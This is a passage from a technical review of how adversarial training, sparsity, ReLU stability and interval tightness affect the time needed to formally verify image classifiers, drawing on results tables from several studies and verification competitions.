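| MNIST, small | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| MNIST, large | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, large | not comparable | 85% | 98% |

The training bounds are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The large networks were also trained with the penalty on high counting thresholds. The missing figure is for a network with 25 times as much weight decay as the others.

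Sparsity rose with the training bound in both small networks. Part of the rise from 79% to 94% on CIFAR-10 may come from training time, because Jia and Rinard used 90 epochs for the network trained without perturbations and 200 for the others, which gave weight decay more time to shrink the others' weights. In the large MNIST network, sparsity fell at the larger bound. It also fell when they trained this design without the threshold penalty, from 86% with no perturbations to 82% with a training bound of 0.3. They trained each network only once, so a four-point difference could be chance.

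### How zeros help a solver

A zero weight removes a term from a constraint, which makes every linear program in the search smaller. It also lowers ‖w‖₁, which narrows the range of the neuron's input, so its ReLU may stay stable at a larger ε. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that removing weights that were already tiny also helps because solvers can run into numerical trouble when the coefficients in a problem differ greatly in size.

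In a binarized network, a zero weight removes a literal from a counting rule, so the solver needs fewer known values to decide the neuron's output. It may also lower the threshold k, because each weight of −1 adds 1 to k in EEV's encoding, and setting that weight to zero removes that 1. The effects of sparsity and low thresholds are therefore hard to separate.

Zero weights should also help integer programming solvers on binarized networks. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) trace much of the difficulty to "big-M" constraints, which use a large constant to switch a condition on or off and leave the relaxation loose. For a counting rule, this constant never needs to exceed the number of inputs with nonzero weights, so a sparser neuron allows a smaller constant.

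### Removing weights from ReLU networks

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues tested how smaller and fewer weights affect an adversarially trained MNIST network. They first added ℓ1 regularisation, at the highest strength that didn't reduce accuracy. They then set every weight with magnitude below 0.001 to zero. The training and verification bounds were both 0.1.

| Training | Verifiable accuracy | Mean unstable ReLUs | Mean build time | Mean solve time |
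|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 19% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| With ℓ1 regularisation | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| With ℓ1 regularisation and pruning | 89.13% | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s |

Accuracy on unperturbed images fell only slightly, from 99.17% to 98.99%. The solve time in the first row comes from 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the other two rows cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of two minutes each, so dividing 2,970 by 22 would exaggerate the speed-up. If every image that timed out in the second row had needed the full hour, the mean would still have been about 500 seconds, so on these figures ℓ1 regularisation made the solver at least about six times faster.

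ℓ1 regularisation also removed two-thirds of the unstable ReLUs, so this step can't show whether shorter constraints or narrower ranges mattered more. Pruning separates the two better. It roughly halved the solve time and cut the build time to a quarter, while the number of unstable ReLUs hardly moved.

This is expected, because the removed weights are so small. A first-layer neuron in this design has 16 weights, so removing those below 0.001 can narrow its range by at most 0.0032 at ε = 0.1. Most of the gain from pruning must therefore have come from smaller linear programs or better numerical behavior.

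Tjeng and colleagues got a similar result from a network with 500 ReLUs in one hidden layer. They zeroed the smallest weights after training and verified the result at ε = 0.1:

| First-layer weights set to zero | Mean time | Images timed out | Error on unperturbed images | Images with a counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312.4 s | 16.45% | 4.18% | 14.36% |
| 50% | 196.0 s | 10.65% | 4.22% | 14.60% |
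| 80% | 69.7 s | 3.23% | 4.22% | 15.03% |
| 90% | 22.2 s | 0.79% | 4.93% | 17.97% |

In the last three rows, they also zeroed 25% of the second-layer weights. After each cut, they scaled up the remaining weights so that the sum of absolute weights in each layer stayed the same. This kept the average of ε‖w‖₁ over the first-layer neurons unchanged, so narrower ranges in that layer probably don't explain the speed-up.

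Mean verification time fell roughly in proportion to the number of first-layer weights left, by a factor of 14 for a tenfold cut. Faster-solving linear programs could produce this pattern even if the search stayed the same length. But the 20-minute limit cut off the slowest runs on the original network, and Tjeng and colleagues don't report how many nodes the solver explored on the pruned ones.

This network had certified training, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training produces zeros. Tjeng and colleagues added ℓ1 regularisation to their PGD-trained networks as well, so those networks don't show it either.

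### Where the zeros are

The share of zeros in a whole network can be a poor guide to verification time. Jia and Rinard compared BinMask with ternary quantization, an earlier method that stores a real number for each weight and sets the weight to zero when that number is near zero. They trained a small network with each method, without perturbations, and verified both on 40 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. The two networks had similar accuracy and total sparsity, but the mean solve time was 756 seconds for the ternary network and 0.002 seconds for the BinMask network.

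The two methods put their zeros in different layers. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions in the image, so each zero there removes many connections between neurons. The connection counts in this table follow from the layer sizes, ignoring the edges of the image:

| Layer | Weights | Uses of each weight per image | Zero weights, ternary | Zero weights, BinMask | Connections left, ternary | Connections left, BinMask |
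|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 256 | 196 | 16% | 91% | 42,000 | 4,500 |
| Convolutional 2 | 8,192 | 49 | 40% | 90% | 241,000 | 40,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 156,800 | 1 | 84% | 83% | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| Fully connected 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 36% | 92% | 640 | 80 |
| Whole network | 166,248 | | 81% | 84% | 309,000 | 71,000 |

The first fully connected layer holds 94% of the weights, so it largely determines the total sparsity. But most of the connections are in the second convolutional layer, where each counting rule has about 154 literals in the ternary network and 26 in the BinMask network. Overall, the ternary network has more than four times as many connections as the BinMask network.

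The mean times differ by a factor of about 380,000, but six of the 40 images reached the one-hour limit on the ternary network and account for about 70% of its mean. The median times, 4.28 and 0.002 seconds, still differ by a factor of about 2,000. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the BinMask network was slightly less sparse overall than the ternary one (79% against 82%) but roughly 90 times faster to verify on average. It again had far more zeros in its convolutional layers.

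Jia and Rinard also changed the sparsity of an adversarially trained network while keeping the training bound at 0.3. Stronger weight decay raised the share of zero weights in a small ternary MNIST network from 80% to 93%, and the median solve time fell from 0.105 to 0.002 seconds. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 94.72% to 89.53%, so the two networks differed in more than sparsity.

Sparser weights alone did not make the large networks fast to verify. On MNIST, the large BinMask network has about half as many connections as its ternary counterpart, based on layer sizes and sparsities, yet the solver reached the one-hour limit on 70% of images for BinMask and 68% for ternary. The average counting threshold was above 115 in both networks. Verification became fast only when Jia and Rinard added the threshold penalty.

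### Pruning with and without tighter ranges

Baninajjar and colleagues make a trained network sparser by solving a linear program for each layer. The program minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and offsets. For every image in a validation set (200 images for MNIST), the label must stay the same and each ReLU must stay on or off as it was before.

They tested the sparser networks with incomplete verifiers. On a network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons at ε = 0.01, the sparser version cut the average time of their own verifier, SafeDeep, from 106 to 35 seconds and raised the share of images it proved robust from 76% to 90%. With ERAN, which uses a faster relaxation, the sparser version of a network with eight such layers took 11 seconds instead of 16, and the share of images proved robust rose from 22.5% to 80%.

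Baninajjar and colleagues also applied the method to two PGD-trained MNIST networks, with training bounds of 0.1 and 0.3. The verifier then proved robustness for more images, and accuracy stayed similar. Adversarial training had evidently not removed all the weights that made the proofs harder.

Sparsity may not explain the whole speed-up, because the sparser networks were also more robust. Baninajjar and colleagues ran the exact verifier Marabou on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and on a sparser version of it, with one query for each of the nine wrong labels for 200 images. Timeouts fell from 954 of the 1,800 queries on the original network to 288 on the sparser one. But in 269 queries, Marabou found a counterexample on the original network and proved that none existed on the sparser one.

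Deleting the smallest weights didn't always make a network easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues tested nine MNIST networks that other researchers had pruned this way, with between 10% and 90% of the weights in each layer removed, and found that none was easier to verify than the original.

This can be consistent with the gains that Xiao and Tjeng found from deleting small weights, because the verifiers differ. An exact verifier with a time limit can finish more proofs if each linear program takes less time. An incomplete verifier usually needs tighter ranges to prove more, and deleting small weights may not tighten them much. For example, if a neuron's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the half with the smallest absolute values contributes about 20% of ‖w‖₁.

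### Comparing sparsity with speed-up

If sparsity were the main reason that a larger training bound speeds up verification, the networks that lost the most nonzero weights should have sped up most. Jia and Rinard's eight networks don't follow that pattern. This table compares each network trained at the larger bound with its counterpart trained at the smaller one, both checked at the highest verification bound:

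| Networks | Change in the number of nonzero weights | Speed-up in solve time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 40% fewer | 119 times |
| MNIST, large | 44% more | 33 times |
| CIFAR-10, small | 33% fewer | 1.8 times |
| CIFAR-10, large | 87% fewer | 1.6 times |

The large CIFAR-10 network lost by far the most weights, but its verification sped up the least. This is only weak evidence against sparsity as an explanation for the speed-up, because there was little solve time to save on CIFAR-10.

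In the small MNIST networks, sparsity could explain part of the speed-up. But the speed-up was 119-fold at a verification bound of 0.3 and too small to measure at 0.1, although the weights were the same at both bounds. If zero weights only made each solver step faster, they should have sped up verification at both bounds. They could explain a speed-up that grows with the bound only if they also shortened the search, for example by letting the solver determine whether more neurons are active or inactive when many pixels are free to vary.

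The large MNIST networks are the clearest counterexample. The one trained at 0.3 was 33 times faster to verify than the one trained at 0.1 even though it had more nonzero weights, so total sparsity can't explain its speed-up.

The position of the zeros might still contribute to the speed-up. In this design, the convolutional layers hold about 5% of the weights but about 85% of the connections before any weights are removed. The network trained at 0.3 could therefore have fewer connections than the one trained at 0.1 if its convolutional layers were sparser. Jia and Rinard don't give layer-by-layer figures for the network trained at 0.1, so their results don't rule this out.

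## How does lower sensitivity to the input shrink the solver's problem?

A network has low sensitivity to its input if small changes to the pixels barely change its neurons and scores. Adversarial training lowers sensitivity, as shown by the larger robustness radii that Bosman and colleagues measured after PGD training. This could help a verifier of a ReLU network. If a neuron responds less to a perturbation, its input has a narrower range, which is less likely to include zero. More neurons are then stable, so the solver has fewer cases to consider.

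Experiments strongly support the last step. The earlier steps depend on how the network became less sensitive, because a verifier can prove some kinds of insensitivity much more easily than others.

### Halving the weights of one neuron

In the earlier two-neuron network, the first neuron computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.3. Its value at the original input (0.5, 0.5) is 0.3 and the absolute values of its weights sum to 2, so it becomes unstable above ε = 0.15. Changing only these two weights, to 0.5 and −0.5, keeps the value at 0.3 but halves the effect of every perturbation on z₁, which raises the threshold to 0.3.

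| ε | Range of z₁, original weights | Lowest relaxed margin | Range of z₁, halved weights | Lowest relaxed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | −0.02 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.28 |

At ε = 0.3, the solver had to branch to prove the original network robust. With the halved weights, only the second neuron is unstable, and the relaxation proves robustness without branching. The new network is also more robust, since its true lowest margin is 0.33 rather than 0.03.

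Halving the offset too would have cancelled the gain, because the neuron's value would be 0.15 and its threshold would be back at 0.15. A neuron becomes more stable only if its sensitivity falls relative to its value's distance from zero, so shrinking a layer's weights and offsets by the same factor doesn't make its neurons more stable.

A neuron can also become more stable without becoming less sensitive to the pixels. For example, raising the original neuron's offset from 0.3 to 0.6 moves its threshold to 0.3 as well.

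### Ruling out wrong labels before the search

Lower sensitivity also narrows the ranges of the scores, so the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues can rule out more wrong labels before the search. Each remaining wrong label adds a binary variable to the solver's problem, which already has one for each unstable ReLU.

Suppose the true label scores 5 on the original image and a wrong label scores 2. If a perturbation can move each score by 2, the true label's score ranges from 3 to 7 and the wrong label's from 0 to 4. These ranges overlap, so the verifier can't rule out the wrong label. If a perturbation can move each score by only 1, the ranges are 4 to 6 and 1 to 3, and the verifier can rule it out. Raising the true label's original score from 5 to 7 would also work, because its range would be 5 to 9 even if a perturbation could move each score by 2. Training that widens the gap between the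 two scores can therefore also simplify the problem before the solver starts.

### Two networks of the same size

Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs, both trained and verified at ε = 0.1. One had certified training and the other had adversarial training with ℓ1 regularisation.

| | Certified training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean unstable ReLUs | 121 | 546 |
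| Mean ReLUs that are always active | 1,553 | 3,383 |
| Mean ReLUs that are always inactive | 3,130 | 875 |
| Mean wrong labels ruled out before the search | 6.57 | 3.14 |
| Mean verification time | 3.52 s | 135.74 s |
| 95th percentile of nodes explored | 0 | 3,529 |
| Images timed out | 0% | 3.00% |
| Error on unperturbed images | 1.89% | 0.96% |
| Error under PGD attack | 4.11% | 4.10% |

The adversarially trained network had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long to verify. Yet PGD produced errors on almost exactly the same share of images in both networks, so they appear about equally robust. The exact verifier found counterexamples for 4.38% of images on the first network and 4.21% on the second, which is compatible with that. So the large difference in verification time doesn't reflect a large difference in how many images are robust.

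The two networks also differ in how their ReLUs are stable. A ReLU that is inactive throughout the perturbation set always outputs zero, so it blocks the perturbation, while an active one passes it on. On average, 65% of the ReLUs in the certified network were always inactive, compared with 18% in the adversarially trained one.

But certified training doesn't always produce mostly inactive neurons. Tjeng and colleagues trained and verified a network of the same design at 0.4, and an average of 4,353 of its ReLUs were always active and only 279 always inactive. Around a typical image, the network is close to a linear function. It was still quick to verify, although it misclassified 26% of unperturbed images.

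### Where training leaves the thresholds

A robust network must respond only slightly to perturbations of any one image, but it must still distinguish different images. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that this low sensitivity to perturbations makes more ReLUs stable. A stable ReLU can still help distinguish images, because it may be active around one image and inactive around another.

This stability doesn't always extend far past the training bound. In the earlier example, a network with certified training at ε = 0.1 had a jump in unstable ReLUs just above ε = 0.102, probably because its training loss included the relaxation error at ε = 0.1. Once a neuron's threshold is past 0.1, the neuron no longer contributes to that error, and moving the threshold further doesn't reduce the loss through this term. Many thresholds may therefore have ended up just beyond the training bound.

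One of the two networks without such a jump was also trained with a certified method, but one based on a different relaxation, so certified training doesn't always produce such a jump. The other was adversarially trained with a bound of 0.15, so there was no particular reason to expect a jump at 0.1.

In this last network, only 55 of the 400 ReLUs were unstable at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is enough to make many more ReLUs stable. But this network also had ℓ1 regularisation in its first layer, so it doesn't show the effect of adversarial training alone.

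If training tends to move thresholds past the training bound, then a network trained at 0.3 should have few unstable neurons at a verification bound of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues give counts for each layer of their adversarially trained control networks, which allow a partial check:

| Training and verification bound | Unstable ReLUs, first layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 | 185 | 32 |
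| 0.2 | 17 | 143 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 83 | 41 |

The first layer has 3,136 ReLUs, and its limits are exact. In the network trained at 0.1, an average of 61 of these ReLUs had thresholds below 0.1. In the network trained at 0.3, 37 had thresholds below 0.3. If every threshold had tripled, the two counts would be equal, so the lowest thresholds must have more than tripled.

This is the most direct evidence here that training with a larger bound makes neurons less sensitive relative to their distance from zero. But it comes from only one network per bound, and the training also included ℓ1 regularisation and a step that removed rarely needed ReLUs, possibly more from some networks than from others.

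### Thresholding filters

Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case in the weights of adversarially trained MNIST networks. The networks used only three of the 32 filters in their first layer, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β), where x is the brightness of one pixel and α and β are constants. If α is positive, the output is zero for every pixel with brightness below β/α.

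For this filter, ‖w‖₁ is just α, so the neuron is unstable when

ε > |x − β/α|

Suppose β/α is 0.5. At ε = 0.3, the neuron is unstable only if the pixel's original brightness is between 0.2 and 0.8. A black pixel can't get brighter than 0.3, so its neuron always outputs zero and removes the perturbation. A white pixel's neuron is always active, so it passes on any change in brightness. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so most of these neurons would be stable even at this large bound.

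These filters are both insensitive and extremely sparse. A network that contains them fits both explanations that Jia and Rinard offer, so its verification time can't show which matters more.

Thresholding filters can also make attacks less reliable, because a neuron that outputs zero has a gradient of zero, which can keep PGD from finding counterexamples. This is called gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that earlier work attributed gradient masking to these filters, but in its own MNIST experiments the number of such filters had no consistent relation to a network's performance or to whether masking occurred. Masking can't invalidate an exact verifier's proofs, because the verifier doesn't use gradients to prove robustness.

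### A penalty on unstable neurons

The comparisons so far involve networks that differ in several ways. Xiao and colleagues ran a more direct test with their stability penalty. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If the neuron is stable, its limits l and u have the same sign, so u·l is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If it is unstable, u·l is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. The penalty is smooth, so it gives training a gradient to follow, which a penalty based only on the signs of l and u would not. The gradient with respect to u·l is largest when u·l is −1. For a neuron with limits of −2 and 2, u·l is −4, where the curve is nearly flat and the gradient is only about 1% of its maximum.

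For a first-layer neuron, u·l equals c² − r², where c is its value at the original image and r = ε‖w‖₁. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by moving c away from zero or by making the neuron less sensitive. Scaling down c and r together also reduces an unstable neuron's penalty, but leaves the neuron unstable. In practice, the penalty still reduced the number of unstable neurons.

Xiao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 in the same way except for the weight given to the penalty. The figures marked "about" follow from the ratios they report:

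| Weight of the penalty | Mean unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 278 | 6.43 s | 98.94% |
| 0.00012 | 101 | 0.49 s | 98.68% |
| 0.0005 | about 45 | about 0.1 s | about 97.9% |

The strongest penalty in the table cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made the solver 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The true speed-up was probably larger, because nearly 3% of the images timed out on the network with no penalty. This is good evidence that making neurons stable speeds up verification, although the penalty may also have changed the networks in other ways, such as their sparsity.

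The experiment doesn't show that lower sensitivity caused the speed-up. Training could instead have made neurons stable by moving their values away from zero, and Xiao and colleagues don't report which happened. Accuracy under PGD attack was almost the same with the milder penalty (95.13%) as without a penalty (95.12%), which suggests that the network's output didn't become much less sensitive.

The penalty cost much more accuracy on CIFAR-10:

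| Training and verification bound | Stability penalty | Mean unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | No | 360 | 21.75 s | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| 2/255 | Yes | 234 | 13.50 s | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| 8/255 | No | 666 | 82.91 s | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| 8/255 | Yes | 54 | 22.33 s | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

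At 8/255, accuracy on unperturbed images fell by about ten percentage points with the penalty, and accuracy under PGD attack also fell, but the verifier proved robustness for almost three times as many images. Without the penalty, the verifier often ran out of time, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%. With the penalty, the range was 20.27% to 22.74%. The penalty may therefore have made the network less robust while making its robustness easier to prove.

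Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one. The number of unstable ReLUs is also a poor guide to verification time when the datasets differ. With the penalty, the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had 54 unstable ReLUs and took 22.33 seconds per image to verify, while the MNIST network had 101 and took 0.49 seconds.

### Insensitivity that a verifier can't easily prove

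A verifier can fail to detect low sensitivity, as a small example network from Xiao and colleagues shows. The network has one input, z, between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons that compute z + 2 and 2 − z. The output is their sum. Both neurons are always active, so z cancels out and the output is always 4. Interval arithmetic gives the first neuron a range of 2 to 3 and the second a range of 1 to 2, so it gives the output a range of 3 to 5.

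The output doesn't depend on the input, but interval arithmetic can't show this, so a ReLU in the next layer could look unstable even though the value it receives never changes.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how much is lost in this way. They divide the width of the smallest interval that contains every possible output by the width that interval arithmetic gives. This ratio, which they call tightness, is 1 when interval arithmetic is exact and close to 0 when it is very loose. For a network of two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the half-widths are:

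- |W₂W₁|ε for the smallest interval
- |W₂||W₁|ε for interval arithmetic

Positive and negative effects can cancel in the first formula because it multiplies the weights before taking absolute values, while the second takes absolute values first. In the example above, W₂W₁ is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, while |W₂||W₁| is 2, so the tightness is 0.

The two formulas agree only if, for each input and output, the effects through different hidden neurons never have opposite signs. With random weights, this almost never happens. Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about 0.056 for two random linear layers with 500 neurons between them, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls further as the network gets wider or deeper.

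A network can therefore become less sensitive in two ways. Its weights can shrink, which reduces both the true width and the width computed by interval arithmetic, or the input's effects on the output can cancel, which reduces only the true width.

Mao and colleagues measured tightness after training a four-layer CIFAR-10 network in several ways. Their measure applies to perturbations around each image that are small enough that no ReLU switches on or off. The training methods included PGD training, certified training with interval arithmetic, and SABR, which applies interval arithmetic only to a small region around an adversarial example.

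| Training | Tightness, training bound 2/255 | Tightness, training bound 8/255 | Accuracy, training bound 2/255 | Accuracy, training bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 | 81.2% | 69.3% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 75.6% | 48.2% |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.803 | 0.977 | 63.0% | 42.2% |

A larger training bound made the intervals tighter with every method. But after PGD training at 8/255, they were still about 140 times too wide. In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a smaller network at many bounds between 0.00001 and 0.05. Tightness rose to 0.98 with interval-based training but barely changed with PGD. PGD training rewards a network for resisting the attack, whether through small weights or cancellation.

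The most accurate networks had the loosest intervals. Mao and colleagues attribute this to how strongly tight intervals restrict the weights, and they conclude that a network doesn't generally need such tight intervals to be robust.

Exact verifiers such as Tjeng and colleagues' are affected less than these figures suggest, because their linear programs account for some of the cancellation. In the third layer of one of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, interval arithmetic marked an average of 70 ReLUs as unstable, but the verifier's tighter limits left only 32. Computing these tighter limits moves some of the work from the search to the build step.

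Even an exact verifier may struggle to prove robustness when a network's insensitivity comes from adversarial training alone. Xiao and colleagues compared an MNIST network that had only adversarial training with a control network that had regularisation and pruning. Their accuracies under PGD attack were nearly equal, at 95.04% and 95.12% respectively. However, the verifier proved robustness for just 19% of images on the first network and 91.58% on the control, despite a much shorter time limit for the control.

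### Do robust binarized networks lead to simpler clauses?

To explain the EEV results, Jia and Rinard suggest that a less sensitive network lets the SAT solver learn simpler clauses about how the network's neurons relate. A learned clause is simpler when fewer guesses are enough to cause the conflict that produced it. ReLU stability can't directly explain these results, because binarized networks have no ReLUs.

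A single neuron shows how this could happen. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when at least 10 of its 20 literals are true. Six of the literals depend on free pixels, and three of those six are true in the original image.

- If 14 literals are true in the original image, 11 of them are fixed. The output is 1 whatever happens to the free pixels, so the solver knows it before making any guess.
- If only 11 literals are true in the original image, 8 of them are fixed. The solver can't infer an output of 1 until it knows that two of the free literals are true.

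In the second case, a conflict involving this neuron may depend on two separate guesses, which would add two literals to the learned clause, whereas in the first case the neuron adds none. Training that moves neurons further from their thresholds could therefore shorten the clauses, and the effect could build up over several layers.

But the same change could speed up the solver without simplifying the clauses. If more neurons are decided at the start, the solver may meet fewer conflicts and learn fewer clauses. In the earlier three-pixel example, the solver finished at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 without learning any clauses. A network that behaved like this on most images would be fast to verify for a different reason from the one Jia and Rinard suggest.

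To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to record three things for each image:

1. the share of hidden neurons that the solver decides before its first guess
2. the number of conflicts
3. the average number of literals in the learned clauses

The comparison should use networks trained with different bounds but verified at the same bound, and only images for which the solver reaches the same answer on both networks. Otherwise, the mix of proofs and counterexamples could affect the result. If the explanation is right, the clauses should be shorter as well as fewer on the network with the larger training bound. The networks would also need similar sparsity and counting thresholds, since either can shorten clauses even when the training bound stays the same.

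Jia and Rinard report none of these measurements, although the solver already creates the clauses, so counting their literals would take little extra work. Yang and colleagues built a solver that learns shorter clauses than EEV's and was about twice as fast, which is some indirect evidence that clause length may matter. But that comparison changed the solver and kept the networks the same, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training shortens clauses. The twofold speed-up is also much smaller than the 33-fold and 119-fold speed-ups on MNIST.

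## When is an adversarially trained network not faster to verify?

Adversarial training speeds up verification most clearly when the networks being compared have the same design and are checked at the same verification bound, and the solver finishes almost every image. Otherwise, an adversarially trained network can take as long to verify as an ordinarily trained one, or longer. It also usually takes longer to verify than a network trained specifically to make proofs easy.

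### When an attack settles the ordinary network

Many verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the 2026 competition, runs PGD first and, if PGD finds nothing, tries to prove the property with fast relaxations. Stronger verifiers also branch if the relaxations fail. PGD often finds a counterexample on a network trained without perturbations, and the verifier can stop there. On a robust network, PGD fails for most images, so the verifier has to attempt a proof.

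As a result, the robust network can take longer to verify on average even if its proofs are faster. Suppose an attack takes 0.1 seconds per image. On an ordinary network, it finds a counterexample for 98% of images, and the other 2% need proofs that take 100 seconds each, so the mean is 2.1 seconds. On a robust network, a proof takes only 10 seconds, but 90% of images need one, so the mean is 9.1 seconds.

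Verifiers settle a large share of real verification problems by finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark named CORA, with networks of a single design trained on three image datasets, using either standard training or one of two methods meant to ease verification. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 131 of the 180 instances, proved robustness for 22 and left 27 unsettled. If each kind of training accounts for a third of the instances, at least 71 of the counterexamples came from the 120 instances whose networks were trained for robustness. Training for robustness therefore doesn't guarantee that most images will need a proof.

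The time saved on an ordinary network also depends on how well the verifier searches for counterexamples. On the same benchmark, the exact verifier nnenum proved robustness for 19 instances, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but found only four counterexamples. In another benchmark, every instance has a counterexample, and some of the counterexamples were designed to be hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50, while the verifier NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly reported proofs for 12 instances.

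EEV shows that a SAT solver can be slow on a network even when nearly every image has a counterexample. Jia and Rinard trained small MNIST networks with ternary quantization, the older way of producing zero weights, and gave the solver up to an hour for each of 40 images. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the counterexamples include any images the network misclassified before any perturbation.

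| Training of the small ternary network | Zero weights | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out | Mean time of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 81% | 0 | 34 | 6 | about 254 s |
| Training bound 0.3 | 80% | 12 | 26 | 2 | about 7 s |

The adversarially trained network needed more proofs, but its finished runs were about 35 times faster on average, even with a larger verification bound (apparently 0.3 instead of 0.1). The two networks have nearly the same share of zero weights, so total sparsity can't explain the difference, although the zeros may lie in different layers.

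These times cover only the SAT solver's search. A quick attack could have found many of the 34 counterexamples and removed much of the ordinary network's disadvantage. Attacks are therefore more likely to affect mean times for verifiers that run PGD first.

### When adversarial training leaves the search too long

Adversarial training can leave a network impractical to verify, as EEV's large networks show. Jia and Rinard trained these networks with and without the penalty on high counting thresholds, and again tested verification on 40 images with a one-hour limit. All the networks in this table use BinMask, Jia and Rinard's method for producing zero weights.

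| Dataset | Threshold penalty | Training bound | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out | Mean solve time | Median solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | None | 1 | 11 | 28 | 2,595 s | 3,600 s |
| MNIST | No | 0.3 | 2 | 12 | 26 | 2,443 s | 3,600 s |
| MNIST | Yes | None | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0.664 s | 0.028 s |
| MNIST | Yes | 0.3 | 21 | 19 | 0 | 0.005 s | 0.005 s |
| CIFAR-10 | No | None | 0 | 38 | 2 | 300 s | 3.2 s |
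| CIFAR-10 | No | 8/255 | 0 | 38 | 2 | 206 s | 0.052 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | None | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1.415 s | 0.048 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 8/255 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0.009 s | 0.011 s |

Without the penalty, the solver timed out on most MNIST images whether or not the network was adversarially trained. The means in the first two rows differ by 152 seconds, which is less than the effect of two timeouts, because each timeout adds 90 seconds to a mean over 40 images. With ternary quantization, the adversarially trained large network was slower to verify, with a mean of 2,828 seconds and 31 timeouts, compared with 2,522 seconds and 27 timeouts for the network trained without perturbations.

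These comparisons don't hold the verification bound fixed. Jia and Rinard checked the adversarially trained large networks at their training bounds, 0.3 and 8/255. They don't state the bound for the large networks trained without perturbations, but they checked the corresponding small networks at 0.1 and 2/255. The MNIST results suggest that they also checked the large network trained without perturbations at 0.1. With the penalty, the solver proved robustness for 70% of images on that network. At 0.3, it proved robustness for only 40% on the large network with a training bound of 0.1, so 70% at 0.3 would be implausibly high for a network with no adversarial training.

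The first two rows therefore show only that adversarial training didn't make the network practical to verify at the bound used in training, not whether it would have made verification faster at 0.1.

Without the penalty, the adversarially trained MNIST network had a higher mean counting threshold than the one trained without perturbations (148 versus 119) and fewer zero weights. Both differences tend to make the solver's work harder, which may explain why the adversarially trained network was not faster to verify. PGD training has no term that would prevent these differences, though another training run might not show them.

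With the penalty, EEV's solver was 133 times faster on the adversarially trained MNIST network, although the verification bound was probably three times as large. On CIFAR-10 it was 157 times faster, even though it had to prove robustness for eight images on the adversarially trained network and for none on the other. Three other solvers were between 88 and about 4,600 times faster on the adversarially trained networks, so the speedup doesn't depend on the design of EEV's solver.

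Lower thresholds may account for part of this speed-up too, because the penalty and adversarial training together may lower them more than the penalty does alone. With the penalty, the MNIST network trained without perturbations had a mean threshold of 3.8 and a maximum of 22.3, while the adversarially trained one had a mean of 2.7 and a maximum of 6.8.

A few hard images can hide a speed-up in the mean verification time, as happened with the CIFAR-10 networks without the penalty. Adversarial training reduced the median time by a factor of about 60, but the mean fell by only a third. The solver timed out on two images for each network, which added 180 seconds to each mean.

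ReLU networks can have the same problem. For example, Xiao and colleagues could prove an adversarially trained MNIST network robust on only 19% of images.

### When the robust network is larger

Larger networks tend to resist attacks better, which gives designers a reason to use them when robustness matters. Jia and Rinard report results for eight pairs, some quoted from Xiao and colleagues, each with a small and a large network trained at the same bound. The large network was more accurate under PGD attack in all eight.

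Xiao and colleagues' networks show how much harder the extra size makes verification. The large design has 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many as the small one. All the networks in this table were adversarially trained with the stability penalty, and the verifier had a solve-time limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Training and verification bound | Network | Mean total time | Timed out | Accuracy under PGD attack | Proved robust |
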